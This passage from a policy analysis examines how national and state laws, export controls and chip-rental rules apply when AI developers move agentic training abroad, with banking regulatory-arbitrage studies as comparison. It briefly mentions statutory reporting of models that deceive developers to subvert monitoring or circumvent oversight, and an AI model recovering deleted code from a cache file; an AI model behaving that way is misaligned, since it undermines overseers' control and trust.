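They also explicitly count later reinforcement learning. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to add the operations from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to those from the first run. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the Californian statute, has the same wording. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports the same rule for Illinois's SB 315. None of these definitions depends on where the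 operations take place, so the agentic stage in B takes the model in the worked example over the threshold in all three states.

The threshold may still miss important models. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning, which suggests that those models are not frontier models under any of the three laws. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

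New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", so either developing a model in the state or using it there can bring it under the law. If a developer pretrained a model in New York, ran the agentic stage in B and sold the model only in other places, the law would still apply because part of the development took place in New York. The words "in part" remove much of the difficulty of locating a divided training run. However, the statute does not say how large the part must be, so a court might have to decide whether a few engineers in Manhattan are enough.

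California's law has no such clause. Read literally, it covers any company in the world that trains a frontier model. But California would probably need some connection to the developer or the model, because the state's courts presume that its laws do not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly says so. Many leading developers have their headquarters in California, which is a sufficient connection.

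Illinois adds a requirement for independent audits starting in 2028, the first of its kind in the country according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under a Senate amendment to the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, the original developer of a frontier model is not responsible for a version modified by an unaffiliated company. The company that modified it counts as the developer if it meets the definition itself.

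In New York and California, the heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The revenue of affiliated companies counts toward this threshold, so a large developer could not avoid these duties by having a subsidiary run the agentic stage in B. An independent start-up there would have lighter duties even if it used as much compute.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a report that covers its intended uses and summarizes their risk assessments. They don't have to disclose in either document how or where they trained the model. New York also requires a disclosure statement, but this covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The New York State Senate's text of the law lets the new state office that administers it consider additional reporting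 requirements, so the office could perhaps ask for information about training without a new statute.

A state might learn about an agentic run if something went badly wrong. New York and California both require developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The report is due within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Composer 2.5 recovered deleted code from a cache file, but that would be far too minor to report.

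State penalties are small compared with the cost of training, which is about $270 million for the agentic stage in the worked example. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines under the EU's AI Act can be much larger. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

### South Korea and China

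South Korea's AI framework act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Its safety duties begin at 10²⁶ operations of cumulative training compute, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The act expressly exempts only defence and national security uses. But its duties fall on businesses that supply AI or build it into their services, so a model that a company keeps for its own research might not be covered.

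China exempts unreleased research more clearly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The rules on training data therefore apply only to developers that provide such a service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked.

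### The worked example under each law

The table shows whether each law would cover the developer's model if the jurisdiction were A, B or C. It assumes the developer has more than $500 million in revenue and sells and uses the model only in C.

| Jurisdiction | As A (headquarters and pretraining) | As B (agentic training) | As C (sale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | No | Yes |
| New York | Yes | Yes | Yes |
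| California | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| South Korea | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| China | No | No | Yes, if the public can use it |

In all of these cases, C's law still applies even if the developer moves the agentic stage to B. The simplest form of arbitrage, in which a company trains in a permissive country and sells in a strict one, therefore does not avoid market rules.

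Rules that depend on where the model is sold or used help A less. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models do not cover models that European developers sell only abroad, so a French company could pretrain in France, run the agentic stage in B and sell only in the United States without having to notify the Commission. New York's law would cover a developer in the same position because part of the development took place in the state, but would not require it to describe the agentic stage.

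### Models that never reach the strict market

A developer that uses its model only internally, in B, avoids most market rules. Agentic models are especially suited to this because they can do the developer's own work, such as writing software and researching how to build better AI.

The European Commission covers part of this gap by counting some internal use as placing on the market. If the developer used the model in B to run a service for European customers, the model might be essential to that service and so count as placed on the market. If it used the model only for research, the Act would probably not apply. The first case could still be challenged, because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it, and a company that keeps a model to itself has arguably not supplied it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the Commission's reading is correct.

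The American laws address internal use more directly. In New York and California, a large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and don't have to describe training. New York's law applies only to models that were developed or are operating at least partly in the state.

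A developer could also use distillation, training a smaller model on its private model's outputs to copy its abilities, and sell the smaller model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of the smaller model does not count the compute used to train the larger one, but does count the compute the larger model used to generate non-public training data. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original law covered distilled models but the final version does not. The developer could therefore run its agentic stage in B, keep that model private and sell a distilled version in C that falls below the threshold. The Commission might argue that both versions are one model, since it defines "model" broadly, partly because developers use techniques such as distillation.

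Developers can also withhold a model from one market and sell it in others. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. The dispute was mainly about data protection law, but it shows that a large developer will sometimes give up European users. A developer with enough customers elsewhere could do the same to avoid declaring its agentic training.

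A developer might not have to give up the EU market permanently. The Commission expects early notification from companies that train a model with a view to selling it in the EU. A developer could say that it had not yet decided where to sell, complete the agentic stage, and notify the Commission once it decided to sell there. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this argument, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

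### Duties that arise after training

New York and California require developers to report on a new model when they release it, and the EU's documentation duty also depends on the model being on the market. These reports and documents can inform customers and help an authority decide whether to allow further sales, but they come too late for an authority that wants to see the agentic tasks and rewards used in training before a dangerous model exists.

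This timing follows from the market trigger. Before training, there is no product, and the authority in C may not know that a company in A plans to sell one there. The AI Act's notification partly overcomes the problem because it depends on planned compute as well as intended sale. A legislature could go further and allow a model to be sold only if the developer had filed a declaration before training it. But a developer that intended to keep the model private would have no reason to file.

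### Whether large markets set global standards

If C is large enough, its rules may shape how a company trains even the models it sells elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in 1995, after California's strict car emissions standards had spread across the United States. Anu Bradford later described the EU's equivalent, the Brussels effect. Either effect can be de facto, where companies follow the strict rule everywhere, or de jure, where other governments copy it.

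The de jure version is happening among American states. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York substantially rewrote its law in March 2026, bringing it close to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois then adopted the same core template. European rules can spread in a similar way. Another bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, would treat a developer as compliant with one of its provisions if the developer had a similar safety protocol and agreed to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act.

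When states copy the same template, they help close the gaps between their rules, but they also copy the template's omissions. Three states now count reinforcement learning towards a threshold, but none requires developers to declare it.

It is harder to predict whether companies would follow a compute-based rule outside the state that made it. In 2022, Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* estimated a chance of about 20 percent that they would follow a rule requiring safety features in any model trained with more than a certain number of operations. It put the chance at about 80 percent each for rules on training data and rules on risky uses of AI.

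Josephson applied Bradford's five conditions: a large market, a government able to enforce the rule, a preference for strict standards, a target that cannot escape by moving, and a product that is costly to make in different versions. A rule based on where companies train would fail the fourth condition, because developers could send the work to data centres in Nevada. Google already had two there and listed none in California. A rule on models entering California would meet the condition, because moving the training would not change the amount of compute used to train the model.

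The estimate was low for two other reasons. First, regulating large training runs lacked public support, and Josephson searched for serious discussion of limits on model size and found none. That objection has largely disappeared, because three states have adopted compute thresholds. Second, a company could use "late forking", which means saving a less-trained version of its model and selling that version in the strict market.

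In the worked example, the developer could use late forking to avoid New York's law. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American threshold. The developer could pretrain outside New York, sell a lightly adapted version of this checkpoint in the state and sell the agentic model elsewhere. New York's law would cover neither version, as long as no part of the agentic model's development, sale or operation took place in the state. The same plan would fail in the EU, where the checkpoint alone is at eight times the threshold.

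But the developer would be selling New Yorkers a much less useful product to avoid publishing some documents. Complying everywhere seems more likely than making two versions when the duty is that easy to meet, so 20 percent is probably too low for today's transparency laws. It may be about right for a rule that could delay or forbid the agentic stage.

A Brussels effect would help A less with declarations than with safety standards. If the EU required safer training, people in A would benefit when the developer used the safer method for all its customers. If the EU required a declaration, it would go to the AI Office, not to A, and the European Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains. New York's office may pass incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to other government bodies, but these do not describe training. A would need to require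 declarations itself or make an agreement with C to share information.

### Limits on enforcement abroad

C's officials cannot inspect the data centre in B, so they have to check the developer's records by looking for inconsistencies, testing the model, or getting help from B's government. A developer that earns a lot of money in C still has a strong reason to comply with a demand for records, because C can stop its sales. A company with no assets in C has less reason to comply, since courts in other countries do not usually collect a foreign government's fines.

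Recall also works badly for models with public weights. The AI Office could order a developer to withdraw such a model from European websites, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. A company that released its weights for free would also lose little revenue if it were shut out of the European market.

The US Constitution also limits what American states can regulate. It gives Congress power over trade between states and with foreign countries, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with that trade, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. MultiState suggests that requiring a connection to the state could help New York's law survive a challenge on this ground, and California's law lacks that protection.

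In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court gave states considerable room to restrict the sale of goods based on how they were produced elsewhere. It upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces, even though almost all of the pork sold there came from other states. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms elsewhere, but the Court rejected a general rule against state laws that affect conduct outside the state.

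That case is a useful precedent for a market-access condition on AI training. Inspecting the pork can't show how much room the sow had, so the law has to depend on records of how it was produced, as a rule on agentic training would. But the ban applied only to pork sold in California. A state that required a declaration for a model trained in B and never sold or used in the state would have a much weaker case.

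Applying state laws to training in a foreign country raises an additional problem, because courts examine state laws more closely when they affect foreign trade, where the United States is supposed to have a single national policy. Congress could also replace the state laws with a stricter or weaker national rule. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

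## Rules that depend on the company's nationality or the origin of its chips

Country A can regulate its own companies wherever they run the agentic stage. Such a rule covers a company that keeps its model away from A's customers, which a market rule does not. The United States has taken this approach to bribery since 1977, when the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Other governments seldom object to such rules in principle, because countries have long governed what their own nationals do abroad.

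A country that supplies essential equipment can attach conditions to the equipment instead. American export controls apply when a chip leaves the United States, when someone resells it from one foreign country to another, and when it changes hands within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also apply to goods made abroad with American technology. The United States can therefore control an Nvidia chip that was made in Taiwan and never entered American territory.

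Controls on equipment cause more friction with other governments. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that used American technology. Britain and France told their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months.

### The American reporting order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is probably the closest the United States has come to requiring training declarations. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their ongoing and planned training, how they protected the model weights against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters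 had to report their location and computing power.

The order applied to "companies" but did not specify whether it covered training abroad. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed regulations that would have settled the question. They would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Companies would have had to report every quarter on relevant training planned for the next six months.

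If A had been the United States, the developer in the worked example would have had to report its model, which took 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in total. Running the agentic stage through a branch in B would not have changed that. The proposed definition might not have covered a separate subsidiary formed under B's law, but it would still have covered the American parent and any engineers directing the run from the United States. The order did not single out reinforcement learning, but officials who received a report of planned training could have asked about the method.

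The bureau never completed the regulations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so there is little evidence of how companies would have responded to a lasting requirement.

### Chinese training on rented chips

The clearest real case of developers moving AI training across borders because of a rule involves Chinese companies and American chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could still use these chips by renting them in other countries.

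The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. A developer moving only an agentic stage could carry less, since the 2-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model fits on one drive.

Larger companies did the same. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of a New York Times report about one such site, a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, owned by the local group YTL. A company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips there for Alibaba.

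The practice also reached Europe. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a contract between Nscale, a British cloud company, and ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring. The contract gave ByteDance access to chips in Norway, and Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for an American stock market listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Investors could easily have missed that most of Nscale's revenue came from a Chinese developer's subsidiary.

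*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company whose Kimi K2.5 model Cursor built on, rents its training compute and prioritizes overseas providers. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American models. A White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

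Renting chips was legal at the time (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026), whereas smuggling them was a crime. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China itself (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). That is over three times the power of DayOne's large Nusajaya site in Malaysia. Some Chinese training on American chips was therefore arbitrage, using rented chips, and some was concealment, using smuggled ones, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much there was of each.

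These companies moved training abroad because they could not legally get the chips they wanted at home, which is a much stronger motive than avoiding a reporting requirement. The case shows that developers can run commercial training in other countries while keeping their headquarters and most of their staff at home, but it is weak evidence about whether having to declare training would make them do so.

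### The licence rule of 2023 and the guidance of May 2026

The United States first targeted Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign offices. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, required exporters from 17 November to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The same applied to Macau and to other countries under an American arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5.

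The rule applied to Chinese companies buying chips in any country, so ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary could no longer buy these chips without a licence. But ByteDance could still rent time on them without one if Nscale bought them, because no chip was then exported to a Chinese company.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights). The control started at 10²⁶ training operations, so it would not have covered the checkpoint in the worked example, which had taken 8 × 10²⁵ when it left A for B. A similar control with a lower threshold could stop the checkpoint from leaving A, which would defeat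 the whole plan. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

That announcement unintentionally led exporters to ask whether the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it into a different part of the regulations. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips companies exported during the year this gap was open.

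On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed, so exporters still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere outside the United States. The guidance let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had and did not restrict renting.

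American policy was inconsistent during these months. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judged applications to export certain chips. Stanciuc notes that Trump cleared sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the chip his officials said smugglers were moving, while the Commerce Department shelved a draft rule on sales to Malaysia and Thailand. After the release of Kimi K3, the bureau's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips.

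### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the renting of advanced chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that the bureau says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it. Its stated aim is to keep companies based in China and the other listed countries from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres.

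An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will use the chips to provide a significant volume of computing to such a company. Officials decide applications case by case. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator may need a licence too. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face restrictions on future exports.

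The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose things like videos or products for users, because the bureau does not consider them as great a threat to national security. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips for TikTok's recommendations. An operator would have to find out whether its customer was doing that or training a language model on the same machines.

The bureau may not have the power to do this, because Congress built its export-control powers around the movement of physical goods. Stanciuc reported in August that it was unclear whether those powers extended to cloud computing. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to settle the matter. In the new rule, the bureau tries to avoid this problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental contract, so that a change of customer can count as a transfer of chips within the host country. Morrison Foerster's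 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deals contestable.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

The rule considers a volume of computing significant if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12 million. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Multiplying by bit length makes different formats comparable, since a chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

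Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP.

Dividing 12 million by this figure gives about 758 chips. The table shows the same calculation for other Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 and H200 | 15,824 | about 760 |
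| B200 | 36,000 | about 330 |

ByteDance's 2,000 or more B200s in Norway total at least 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, their total was more than three times the threshold.

758 H100s are very few for a leading developer. The agentic stage in the worked example needs about 67,000 of them for twelve weeks, so it would take 20 years at the threshold of 758. In twelve weeks, 758 H100s could do about 7 × 10²³ operations of reinforcement learning, which is enough to improve a small model but only about 1 percent of what that stage needs.

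A Chinese developer might try to stay below the threshold by renting a few hundred chips in each of many places. To prevent this, the rule adds up computing across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Pretraining across several sites would probably fit that description, but agentic training might not, since the clusters that produced rollouts for Composer 2 had no direct link to the trainer. If unrelated companies owned ten such clusters, each might believe it was providing less than a significant volume and be unaware of the others.

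### Five countries and the American exemption

The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from these countries, and it can add others. Morrison Foerster says the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

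In the five countries, companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the exemption depends on monthly reports. Morrison Foerster reads the rule as requiring whoever exports or transfers the chips to file these reports. The reports should help the bureau learn where American companies are sending chips, but they are meant to prevent diversion, not to reveal what the companies train.

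The bureau also says it will watch for host countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system. It could also put foreign companies and individuals on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts their access to American goods, or temporarily ban exports to them.

A host like country B would find these threats hard to ignore, because it needs chips to attract data centres and nearly all the best ones depend on American technology. The Business Times also reports that Malaysia planned to warn its data centres about companies on American blacklists. A government in A's position could use similar pressure to get B to require training declarations, but only if it cared about declarations as much as Washington cares about Chinese access to chips.

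### Early effects

In early December 2026, the rule had been in force for just over two weeks. Data centres with existing Chinese customers still had more than two months to apply for licences, so most of the evidence so far consists of expectations.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times reports that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Faisal says its next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. These are internal forecasts from unnamed sources, and they assume a complete loss of access, which has not happened yet.

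Z.AI, another Chinese developer, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed that date. One of the sources attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation, so the chip rule does not explain all of it. The source said the rule could now push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Such efficiency gains would reduce the effect of any limit on chips.

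Cloud companies seem to have reacted faster than developers. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, as Morales reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026). Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Asian data centres have approached American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell by 7 percent in the weeks after the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, though a change that small could have other causes.

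SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may now train in China and use foreign data centres to run finished models. Since the rule applies to running models as well as training them, they would still need to keep the work done abroad below the threshold or find a licensed operator.

### Companies that change their headquarters

A developer could try to escape a nationality rule by changing its nationality, but the whole company would have to move. The American rules still cover ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore because they depend on where the subsidiary's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

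Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and programming, began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and cut jobs in Beijing. If a company moves both its headquarters and its ultimate parent out of China, it is no longer headquartered there under the plain wording of the American rules, even if its founders are Chinese citizens. It could then rent chips in Norway or Japan without the chips' operator needing a licence to serve a Chinese company. Importing its own chips into Singapore would still require a licence, because Singapore is now among the five countries.

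Moving a company's headquarters only on paper might not be enough to avoid the licence requirement. Under the November rule, data centres and exporters are expected to investigate whether anyone in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. But the licence requirement refers only to headquarters, so it is uncertain how much a Chinese shareholder would matter if the company's management had really moved.

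A government can reduce this problem by basing its rules on ownership. In 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses at least half owned by those companies. It suspended the rule about six weeks later, during trade negotiations with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension to 10 January 2027. Ownership is harder to change than an address, but a rule that covers more foreign companies gives other governments more reason to bargain against it.

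The country a company leaves may also continue to apply its rules to that company. Meta agreed to buy Manus, which had moved its headquarters out of China, in December 2025. In January, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, so its case is better evidence about moving headquarters than about moving large training runs.

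Leaving would be less useful to an American developer, because the chip trigger would still apply after the nationality trigger no longer did. The Redwood Research essay on departing companies relies on the same point. A could also extend its declaration duty to any model whose training began in A or under a company based there at the time, so that a developer could not avoid the duty by moving its headquarters between pretraining and the agentic stage.

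### Access to chips and knowledge of training

None of the chip rules requires a developer to declare a training method. A licence under the November rule depends on who the customer is, how much computing it gets and whether it falls under the exemption for recommender systems. A Chinese developer with a licence could pretrain a model, run agentic training or answer customers' questions, and the rule would not require it to report which.

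American developers are even less affected. If A is the United States and B is Malaysia, the developer in the worked example can fill a Malaysian data centre with its own chips under the exemption for American companies. The monthly reports to Washington would cover the chips but not the agentic tasks or rewards, so Washington would not learn about this stage through the rule that did most to stop companies from moving training abroad.

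Congress or the bureau could use the same trigger to require a declaration as a condition of receiving or using advanced chips. The requirement would apply in most places where a developer could find enough computing power, since every AI project that disclosed its chips in the survey by Richardson and colleagues used American designs. It would cover both foreign and American developers, and they could not avoid it by moving their headquarters. Few other countries could copy it. Britain and Brazil, for example, can regulate their own companies abroad but have no comparable control over the chips those companies use.

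Rules based on the origin of chips also become weaker if developers find other suppliers. Huawei's data centre in Horinger already has more computing capacity than the agentic stage in the worked example needs. A developer that accepted Chinese chips and Chinese jurisdiction could run the stage there without asking the US government for access to Nvidia chips. Most American companies would not consider that today, but each new condition on American chips gives foreign developers another reason to buy elsewhere.

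## What finance shows about activity moved across borders

Nobody can yet measure how developers would respond to a duty to declare agentic training, and the closest measurements come from banking. Banks work in many countries under different rules and report their business in detail. Economists have found from these reports that business moves to places with lighter rules. The shift is usually gradual, but it was fast and large in one market where moving cost almost nothing.

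### Lending and lighter rules

In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) studied the claims (loans, bonds and other investments) that banks from 26 countries held on borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They compared the annual growth of these claims for each pair of countries with data from three worldwide surveys of banking rules, adjusting for income, distance, shared language, legal institutions and other differences.

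Other things being equal, claims on the recipient country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities grew 2.25 percentage points a year faster than claims on the one with the most. The average growth rate was 2.89 percent. If the 2.25-point gap lasted ten years, claims on the less restrictive country would end up about 25 percent larger.

The table shows how much faster or slower claims grew, in percentage points a year, where a rule was stricter. In the last row, "stricter" means one step higher on the survey's scale, and in the others it means one standard deviation higher.

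| Stricter rule | Effect when the banks' own country has it | Effect when the recipient country has it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements | +1.05 | −0.77 |
| Transparency of financial statements | +1.60 | −0.93 |
| Powers of the supervisor | +1.29 | −1.15 |
| Limits on owning non-financial firms | +1.30 | −1.97 |

The transparency row is the closest to a training declaration because it concerns disclosure. It is also one of the less certain results, since disclosure and audit rules had weak or insignificant effects in some versions of the analysis.

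Differences in regulation influenced banks much more when the recipient was a developed country with strong property and creditor rights. A developer sending secret model weights to country B would probably also want strong property rights and reliable courts, so the most likely hosts for arbitrage are well-run countries that happen not to require declarations.

It is hard to prove that the rules caused the flows, because governments may also change their rules in response to flows. Houston and colleagues tried to exclude this possibility by predicting each country's rules from facts such as its latitude and ethnic diversity, and the results held. But latitude could also affect lending other than through the rules.

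Banks also buy other banks in countries with lighter rules. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 cross-border deals between 1995 and 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets. Share prices rose when the deals were announced, more so when the buyer's home country was stricter. Karolyi concludes that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may be no cause for concern. However, share prices do not measure any cost to depositors and taxpayers.

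Whether a rule pushes business abroad depends partly on what it applies to. Franch, Nocciola and Zochowski used data on individual euro-area banks to compare several types of regulation. When a country tightened rules on particular loans, such as limits on mortgage size relative to house value, banks lent more in other countries. When it raised capital requirements, which apply to the bank itself, banks lent less abroad. A declaration duty that covers only training on A's territory resembles the mortgage limit, while one that covers A's companies everywhere resembles the capital requirement.

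Home-country rules also seem to have had a larger effect than host-country rules after the 2008 financial crisis. Ichiue attributes about half of the fall in banks' foreign claims relative to GDP between 2007 and 2013 to regulatory changes, and finds that those in the banks' home countries mattered more.

### Risks that banks take abroad

A bank that already operates in several countries can respond to strict rules at home by taking more risk abroad. *When the cat's away the mice will play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) looks for this behaviour in 16 countries in central and eastern Europe, where western banks own most of the banking sector. It uses a survey that asked 9,613 firms whether banks had refused them credit or discouraged them from applying.

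The survey data did not include the banks' names, so the team mapped the bank branches in 1,976 cities, towns and villages and averaged the banks' home-country rules in each place, weighted by number of branches. In Kuresaare, Estonia, two Swedish banks had three branches between them and a Finnish bank had one, so Swedish rules counted for three-quarters of the average. The team treated firms without externally audited accounts as the riskier borrowers.

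In a 2011 draft, Ongena and colleagues report that an unaudited firm was 6.9 percent less likely to be refused credit where local banks faced tight restrictions on their activities at home than where they faced loose ones. The restrictions made no difference for audited firms. Strict capital requirements at home had a similar but less consistent effect, mainly when home supervision was weak.

Other strict rules had the opposite effect. Banks from countries that limited competition were more careful abroad, perhaps because comfortable profits at home gave them less reason to take risks. The study could not establish the mechanism, and it inferred which banks each firm had dealt with from branch locations. Popov nevertheless warns in the European Central Bank's *Research Bulletin* (2012) that strict regulation may move risk to other countries instead of eliminating it. An AI developer could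 similarly keep its cautious projects in A and run its riskiest agentic training through a subsidiary in B.

### How euro swap trading left New York

American rules on interest rate swaps led to a much faster move. In a typical swap, one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a rate that changes with the market. Dealers, mostly large banks, used to trade swaps privately. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required more open trading, and new electronic platforms opened under it in October 2013. From February 2014, any "US person" had to trade the most common swaps on these platforms, even when the other party was foreign.

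*Centralized Trading, Transparency and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2018) examines trades through a London clearing house from January 2013 to September 2014. The share of euro swap trading between American and non-American parties fell abruptly from about 20 percent to 5 percent.

Most of this change was nominal, because the same banks were sending trades through Europe that would previously have gone through their American desks. Among dealers with desks both in the United States and elsewhere, the non-American desks' share of euro trades with other dealers rose from 75 to 95 percent. Dealers that already did nearly all their trading from Europe hardly changed their behaviour.

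Dollar swaps did not move, because American firms dominate that market and a dealer can hardly avoid trading with them. The dealers' customers did not try to avoid the platforms either, which made it easier to compare prices. The rules saved customers in the dollar market an estimated $3 million to $6 million a day relative to the euro market.

Benos and colleagues suspect that dealers moved to keep control over whom they traded with, which would help them shut out new competitors. They say the evidence is consistent with this motive but doesn't directly prove it. If they are right, the dealers moved more to avoid the effects of openness than to avoid the cost of complying. Developers might likewise care more about keeping their methods from competitors than about the paperwork of a declaration.

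The dealers could move quickly because they already had offices, staff and licences in Europe. Only a developer that already rents a large cluster in B could move as quickly.

### How American swaps rules followed the banks abroad

Congress had reason to expect that swaps traded abroad could cause losses at home. In 2008 the American government rescued the insurer AIG, largely because of swaps sold by a subsidiary that ran much of its business from London. The Dodd-Frank Act therefore applies American swaps rules to foreign activities that have a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce.

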